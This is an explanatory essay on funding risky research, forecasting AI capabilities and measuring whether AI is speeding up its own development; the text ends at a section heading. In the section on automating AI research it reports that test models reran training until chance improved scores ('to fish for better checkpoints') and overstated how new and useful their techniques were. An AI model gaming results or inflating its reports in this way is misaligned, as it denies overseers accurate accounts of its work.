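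Backing three types of vaccine protected the US government if a whole approach failed, and backing two of each type protected it if one company made a mistake. If the government had backed only the Oxford vaccine, which many experts favoured early on, Americans would have waited longer for a less effective vaccine.

A portfolio helps more when its bets are more independent. If six vaccines each have a 30% chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 88%. If vaccines of the same type always succeed or fail together, that chance falls to 66%. All six of these vaccines used the spike protein, so they would probably all have done badly if the spike had been a poor target.

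Warp Speed was an unusually easy case for this approach. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion, so avoiding even 1% of that would have covered the programme's cost almost nine times over. The government also knew exactly what it wanted, and large trials could show within months which candidates worked. Someone funding early research into superconductors or neural networks has neither of these last two advantages.

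### Letting one person decide

Committees tend to choose proposals that nobody dislikes. Agencies modelled on ARPA, now called DARPA, instead hire programme managers for a few years and let them choose, change and end projects. DARPA's early support for mRNA vaccines came about this way.

Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied ARPA-E, a US energy agency that follows this model. They found that its managers preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. So the managers use their freedom to take risks that ranking proposals by average score would discourage.

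It is less clear how well those risks turn out. Goldstein and other colleagues found that a small group of start-ups funded by ARPA-E later filed patents at about twice the rate of comparable companies, but were no more likely to raise venture capital or be bought. DARPA has had spectacular successes, including the ARPANET, but nobody has published an equally careful list of its failures. Such a list would include the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 and fell far short of the machine intelligence it had promised.

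A *golden ticket* gives reviewers a little of the same freedom by letting each of them choose one proposal to fund, even if the others disagree. Denmark's Villum Foundation has used a version of this in a programme for unconventional ideas, in which the reviewers don't know who the applicants are.

Golden tickets, which let one reviewer get a proposal funded over the others' objections, help only if at least one reviewer loves the proposal. They might rescue few novel proposals if reviewers disagree no more about those than about others, as in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment. No controlled trial seems to have shown whether golden-ticket projects do better or worse than the ones they replace.

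### Lotteries

In a *partial lottery*, reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using one in 2013 for a small programme of unusual research. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when proposals are too close in quality to rank.

The case for lotteries is strongest where reviewers' scores do little to predict which of two good proposals will do better. Researchers found this to be true of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A random draw also can't be biased against novelty, although reviewers may still be biased when they decide which proposals enter it.

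When researchers surveyed applicants to the New Zealand programme, 63% of those who replied found the lottery acceptable and 25% did not. Winners liked it more than losers did. Most applicants didn't reply, so support among all applicants could be quite different. The British Academy, which began a lottery trial in 2022, reported that its applicants and winners had become more diverse.

None of this shows that lotteries fund more breakthroughs, and testing whether they do would take a very large trial. Suppose 1% of ordinary grants lead to a breakthrough and a new funding method doubles this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a funder would need about 2,300 grants of each kind and then have to wait a decade or more. Trials of funding methods therefore usually measure who applied, how long the decision took and whether people thought it was fair.

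Unlike a committee, a lottery lets researchers later measure what the funding achieved by comparing winners with losers, because chance decides who gets the money.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments also want to recognize technologies early so that they can prevent harm. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change, and that by the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*.

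In the late 1970s, when the ARPANET connected about a hundred computers, Vint Cerf and his colleagues settled on internet addresses 32 bits long, which allow about 4.3 billion combinations. Longer addresses would have been easy to adopt then, but few people could have imagined needing them. Engineers agreed on a replacement in the 1990s, but in 2025 only about half of Google's users were connecting with it.

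One reply is that people often know more at the start than the dilemma suggests. Public health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale, but the United States didn't finish banning it for ordinary cars until 1996. The main obstacle was that the companies selling it had more influence than the people warning about it, and better forecasting wouldn't have changed that.

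Governments can also sometimes control a technology after it is widely used. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans for decades when chemists warned in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and they later agreed to end it. It helped that chemical companies could make substitutes.

Collingridge advised governments to assume they would make mistakes, rather than count on better forecasts, and to prefer technologies and policies that are cheap to correct. That means being wary of projects that are very large, take many years to build or need their own infrastructure. His advice resembles the argument for small early grants, since in both cases the decision-maker pays something now to be able to change course later.

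Rules can also be revised as evidence comes in. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the following year and agreed on strict precautions, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. It began to relax them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. AI developers apply a similar idea when they promise to take further precautions if a system's capabilities reach certain thresholds.

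### The cost of false alarms

Nearly all bets at 1.6% fail, so each one has to be cheap. In 1989 the state of Utah put about $5 million into cold fusion, which two chemists at its university claimed to have discovered. The institute it paid for closed within about two years. That was embarrassing but affordable, and if cold fusion had been real it would have been worth vastly more than 63 times as much. (Whether the chance was ever as high as 1.6% is another matter.)

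Larger bets are harder to defend. The US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a maker of unusual solar panels, which went bankrupt in 2011 as ordinary panels became much cheaper. The failure became a political scandal. The same department lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan early, but the government earned little more than interest. Officials who are blamed for every failure and get little credit for a success will become cautious, even if the programme as a whole is worthwhile.

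False alarms about harm are harder to notice than failed investments, which funders eventually find out about. A government that bans a harmless technology early may never learn what it has lost, because nobody is allowed to develop the technology far enough to show that the fears were wrong. The Asilomar precautions avoided this problem by letting most experiments continue under controlled conditions, and those experiments produced the evidence for relaxing the rules.

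## Do new AI abilities show in earlier or smaller systems first?

Some AI developers have promised to take extra precautions when a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of ability set in advance. They therefore need to predict a model's abilities before they finish training it. Scaling laws let them predict its average error fairly well, but success at a particular task is harder to predict because it can stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise quickly.

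Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p will complete the task with probability p^20:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model with 80% accuracy on each step will complete about 1% of such tasks. If each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the last, the next three will complete about 12%, 36% and 60%, although accuracy per step rises gradually, from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%. A weaker model with 70% accuracy completes about one task in 1,250, so on a test of 100 tasks it would probably score zero, the same as a model with no ability. On real tasks, a mistake often doesn't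 mean failure, because a model can sometimes notice it and go back.

### The argument about emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

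In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly right answer. Suppose an answer has L digits and a model gets each one right with probability p. As p rises, the chance of a perfect answer, p^L, stays low and then climbs steeply, while the expected number of wrong digits, L(1 − p), falls in a straight line. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by roughly counting wrong digits, the improvement looked gradual.

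In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) partly defended the original idea. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of the same data, and found that models with the same average error did equally well on various tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, however, models improved only after their average error fell below a certain threshold, even under a scoring rule that gave partial credit. So average error was a better guide than size, but researchers still couldn't predict from the results of models above the threshold what would happen below it.

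Schaeffer's group was probably right about many of the published examples. But this is of limited help to forecasters, because the group chose the smoother scoring rules after larger models had already succeeded. Someone working with small models in advance would have to guess which partial score mattered and how high it had to get before the model was useful.

### Predicting from smaller models

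OpenAI made one of the best-known forecasts of this kind before it finished training GPT-4 in 2022. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. The formula was:

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is the computing power used in training, the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. Taking the logarithm makes a change from one success in 10,000 to one in 1,000 as visible as a change from 10% to 100%. The predictions were accurate for most groups of problems. But OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems because the method works only if small models solve a problem at least occasionally, so it couldn't be used on abilities that the small models lacked completely.

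Other researchers have tried similar finer-grained scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a group that detected very low success rates and used them to derive a scaling law for individual tasks, though only with models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. The survey also explains that multiple-choice tests pose a harder problem, because a model may give the right answer a higher probability than before and still choose wrongly if the probability of a wrong answer has risen even more.

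Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to study abilities that small models don't yet show. It works roughly like this:

1. Take several small models that do no better than chance on a task.
2. *Fine-tune* them, which means training them further on examples of that task. Some of them will now succeed.
3. Repeat this with different amounts of training data. With more examples, weaker models start to succeed.
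4. Fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate how capable a model must be to succeed without fine-tuning.

Researchers tested whether small models could be used to predict the abilities of larger ones on four benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded. In some cases, results from the small models correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. The computing power used to train leading models was then growing roughly fourfold every year, so even a good result would have given only about a year's warning. The forecaster also has to think of the ability first and collect examples of it.

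A third approach is to fit one trend to many existing models. David Owen found in 2024 that scores on two broad collections of tests followed an S-shaped curve that could be extended to larger models. Extending such a curve means assuming that new models resemble old ones. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained with the same computing power can perform differently because their training data differ.

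Later tests of these methods have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend, after suitable adjustment, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports results from a neural network trained to extend other models' accuracy curves. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data. This is a clear improvement, but all the models were openly available and the tasks already had tests. A small average error could also include a large miss on the one task a developer is worried about.

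### Mathematics from 2021 to 2026

Mathematics is a useful case because the answers are easy to check and several groups of forecasters wrote down what they expected. These are some of the main forecasts:

| Forecast made | What forecasters could see | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2021 | 6.9% on MATH | 12.7% by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| 2022 | About 50% on MATH by the summer | 2.3% or 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold-level score in July 2025 |
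| Around the start of 2025 | 2% on FrontierMath, then 24% | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |

In 2021, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere published MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school math competitions. Extrapolating from existing models, they estimated that if accuracy kept rising with size at the same rate, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40%. GPT-3 had fewer than 10^12. They concluded that increasing size alone would not be enough.

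Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, then paid for a forecasting contest. He was surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50% as early as 2025. Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. Google made Minerva by training an existing language model further on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva also wrote out its working step by step, answered each question many times and chose the most common answer. The original extrapolation failed because it assumed that only the size of the models would change.

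Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a separate prediction. Samotsvety thought there was only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50% even in 2026. The contest's website limited how much uncertainty some forecasters could express, but Samotsvety had no such limit, so the limit doesn't explain the miss. The contestants also underestimated progress on a test of general knowledge, though they were too optimistic about making image recognition resistant to deliberate tricks.

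After this surprise, some forecasters did much better. Steinhardt made his own predictions for June 2023, and the actual score, 69.6%, was near the middle of his range. By then he could see which techniques were working and estimate how much more each might add.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions. Minerva's result was public by the end of the tournament, which gave them reason to expect further progress in mathematics. Even so, the superforecasters' median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest competition for school students, was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

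In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 out of 42 on that year's Olympiad problems, one point short of gold. They needed people to translate the problems into a formal language and took up to three days on some problems. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked from the ordinary text within the students' time limit and scored 35, enough for gold. Anyone following the competition could see by 2024 that AI was close to gold, but forecasters in 2022 had thought it very unlikely.

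The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four AI questions, including one about the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The participants overestimated progress in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about all technology. Across all 38 settled questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though many of those questions concerned things that change slowly, which favored the rule.

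Forecasters did better on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult math problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median forecast was almost exactly right. In the same survey, forecasts were about 13 points too low for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and 20 points too low for Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

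### From a better bound to a proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. It says that all the zeros that carry information about the prime numbers lie on one particular line. If that is true, primes are spread out about as evenly as mathematicians had hoped. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. That month, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised the proven minimum to 67.2%.

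Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to work on the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The new bound combined several existing lines of research, and Sumner contributed little beyond encouragement.

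Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* went further and said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". A bound of 67.2% still leaves infinitely many zeros unaccounted for, so that was a reasonable description of the mathematics. But Claude had also shown that it could use specialists' published results to find something important they had missed.

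Other signs of this ability appeared that autumn. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anthropic also reported that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, but many people had been working for several years to put its proof into a form that a computer could check.

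On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

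According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and an AI model can do together, but not of how far Claude would have got alone.

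An observer in October 2026 could have expected AI to help solve more famous problems, but would have found it much harder to predict that the Riemann hypothesis would be one of them, or that it would be solved within weeks. Benchmark scores would have helped little, because no benchmark could measure how far anyone was from an unknown proof.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models, tracks a more general sign of progress. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

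1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
2. It gives an AI model the same tasks, usually six times each, along with tools such as the ability to run programs.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. It finds the point on the curve where the chance is 50%.

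The curve has this form:

P = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^b]

P is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is 12 hours and b is 0.8, the model succeeds on about 80% of two-hour tasks and 22% of 60-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and AI models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. It always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

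METR's first paper on the horizon, in 2025, estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has since grown faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025. Greenblatt had thought even faster growth was plausible, with the horizon reaching eight hours by August 2025.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake a few months later. In January 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 to allow for the recent speed-up. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed that the horizon would actually pass 100 hours by December. Extending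 the 2025 pace alone would have given about 39 hours, so her original forecast depended heavily on which years she used.

By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. Its 95% range for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's largest task set had 31 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of them (METR, 2026). In May it added a warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

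Forecasts of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, the length of task it can complete alone, were almost impossible to check. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared 19 models' horizons with their general test scores and predicted 16 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's unusually large jump in test scores into extra doublings of the horizon and predicted 87 hours. Both forecasts relied on the relationship between test scores and horizons in earlier models.

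On 20 November 2026, METR released a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Progress was harder to establish on tasks that require judgement.

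### Is the trend measuring the right thing?

Statisticians have criticized the assumption that each tenfold increase in task length is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steady doubling time could therefore hide a change in how fast models were improving.

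Another reanalysis suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could also be wrong, but the reanalysis did not test this.

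The tasks also differ from most jobs. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can usually check. It compares AI with someone new to a project rather than an employee who knows it well. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the quality of the whole result.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. He estimated that, at an 80% success rate, horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam had to convert general test scores into METR horizons. Employees may also give AI unusually awkward tasks. But the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and OpenAI has reported that its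 models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar shortfall when it tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of the models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

The horizon trend is still useful early evidence of how quickly AI is improving at software tasks with checkable results. In 2025, when the best models could manage only tasks of a few hours, it gave people a reason to expect day-long tasks within a year or two. The trend doesn't show which new ability will come next, and it can't be converted directly into a date when AI will be able to do a particular job.

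Models are also improving at work that requires judgement, though from a lower level. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Yet Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

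## What signs are being watched that AI is speeding up its own development?

AI developers already use their models to help build new ones. If this speeds up research, better models will arrive sooner, and they may be better at research too. People began looking for signs of this feedback loop years before it had any measurable effect. They now have to judge those signs without knowing the outcome, as observers of the ARPANET did in the 1970s.

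### The feedback loop

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and studies their risks. Its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, uses the term *AI R&D automation* for the growing share of research work that developers hand over to AI. *Recursive self-improvement* usually means that AI does all of this work without people. According to AISI, AI agents now write code, fix research infrastructure, run experiments and, in some projects, propose ideas, but people still set priorities and judge the results.

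Faster research doesn't have to lead to runaway progress. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, focus on the returns to software research, r. This is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. In a simple model where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the time each doubling of quality takes, compared with the one before, is:

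next doubling time / last doubling time = 2^((1 − r)/r)

Suppose one doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.5, they take 24, 48 and 96 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. Progress might also slow if researchers have to wait for chips to run experiments on, or for new models to finish training.

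Nobody has a reliable estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

### Canaries and checklists

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to choose which signs to watch. They named it after the birds that warned coal miners of poisonous gas. It works roughly like this:

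1. Choose the development you want to be warned about.
2. Ask a range of experts which abilities AI would need first.
3. Draw a map with an arrow from each ability to the others it would make possible.
4. Watch the abilities with the most outgoing arrows. These are the canaries.

One of their maps drew on Cremer's earlier interviews about the limits of deep learning. It suggested watching for flexible memory, a system's ability to store knowledge that it can retrieve and update, because several other abilities seemed to depend on it.

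Experts using this method must state what depends on what, so others can check their reasoning. But the method gives no dates or probabilities, and AI may not follow the route that experts expect. An early warning sign, or "canary", is also only as useful as the test for it, and some, such as "flexible memory", are hard to test for.

In AI research, the obvious candidates for signs to watch are whether AI can choose a worthwhile question and notice that an approach has failed, since the value of all later work depends on these abilities. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers who expected engineering to be automated before idea generation. Most of them also predicted that AI research would speed up significantly once models could solve the engineering tests used at the time.

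Models have since come close to doing that. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, though some of the test's problems had probably leaked into models' training data. If the researchers Owen interviewed were right, a speed-up should have become visible around this time.

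Epoch AI divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings would show which tasks still need a person. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far automation could go. It sets out the assumptions behind their views and the evidence that could help settle the disagreement.

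### METR's estimate

The most direct evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not pay for the assessment but let METR use its models for free.

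METR relied partly on an Anthropic index that combines many test results into one score. Most of these tests have clear goals and checkable answers. The score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to a chart that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduces in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

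The estimate depends on METR's method of analysis, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

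A speed-up could also have causes other than AI. Epoch AI found that progress became two to three times faster on three of four measures when *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. The fourth showed no acceleration. Reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, within METR's baseline period, so the acceleration that came with them can't simply be the same speed-up. But it shows that a new training method can have an effect this large.

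METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change at Anthropic. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the change in test scores, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

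### What the companies report

Infobae reported in October 2026 that engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). Anthropic estimated in a September post that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an independent check would be valuable.

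Code is easier to count, but it is hard to tell how much the extra code speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from standard economic models that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which may not hold, because AI can make it easy to write long programs that nobody would previously have bothered with. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

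In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and although AI wrote most of its production code, about 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

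Kavukcuoglu evidently didn't mean full automation, since people were still steering most of the changes. AI may have begun to make a bigger difference during those weeks, or it may have helped produce particular models without changing the long-run trend. I give more weight to the October figures than to a remark in an interview, although the company chose and measured both.

### Can AI do a whole research project?

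Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, devised a *shadow evaluation*. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference.

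The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

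The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model and different software and found nearly all the same faults.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent human invention, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper describing that invention.

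GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also overstated how new and useful their techniques were in their write-ups, so a person had to check everything.

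Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better but still fell short of the human paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out an idea, not just thinking of one.

The comparison sets a high standard because the human method was a published success. Most human attempts to improve training presumably fail too, and the test doesn't show how often a good researcher with the same resources would have done better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, but recent models score much better than models from a year earlier would have.

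### How these results fit together

AI can make research much faster without being able to do it alone. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 80 are engineering and 20 are deciding what to do and what the results mean. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours and the researcher is about 3.6 times as fast. An agent doing the whole project alone could still fail at deciding what to do or interpreting the results.

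Faster researchers don't speed up overall progress by the same amount. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be if AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress:

- Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute grows at its usual pace, methods must improve faster to make up for it. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.
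- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, research speeds up only by the square root of the increase in work. Researchers therefore need to be four to nine times as fast.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may need to be about ten.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's own estimate. Cotra stresses that her estimate is very uncertain. She took no part in METR's investigation and did not see the redacted evidence.

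The results are hardest to reconcile here. For researchers to be ten times as fast, the parts of their work that AI doesn't speed up must take less than a tenth of the original time. In the example above, they take a fifth, so even instant engineering would make the researcher only five times as fast. If Cotra is right, AI must also be saving researchers a lot of time on judgement, perhaps by helping them to read, compare and discard ideas. Anthropic's unreleased models may also be better at this than the models in the two tests. Otherwise, METR's estimate of AI's contribution may be too high.

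The signs would also appear at different times:

| Sign | Result in 2026 | When it would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes whole research projects | Mostly fails | Before full automation |
| Share of research that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic in August | As automation spreads |
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 90% at Anthropic in September | Early, but has little room left to rise |
| Growth in overall test scores | Nearly doubled at Anthropic, steady at Google DeepMind in October | Some time after research speeds up |

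Test scores are a lagging sign because researchers first have to turn better methods into a finished model. A change in the trend is also hard to see at first. If scores began rising 29 points a year instead of 15, a model released three months later would be only 3.5 points above the old trend, which could just mean it was an unusually good model. Google DeepMind's steady index therefore doesn't rule out a speed-up that began in the autumn.

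Whole-project tests are an early sign of full automation, but someone who watched only those tests would have had little warning of the partial speed-up that METR measured, and would have concluded in October that little had changed.

### Anthropic's threshold

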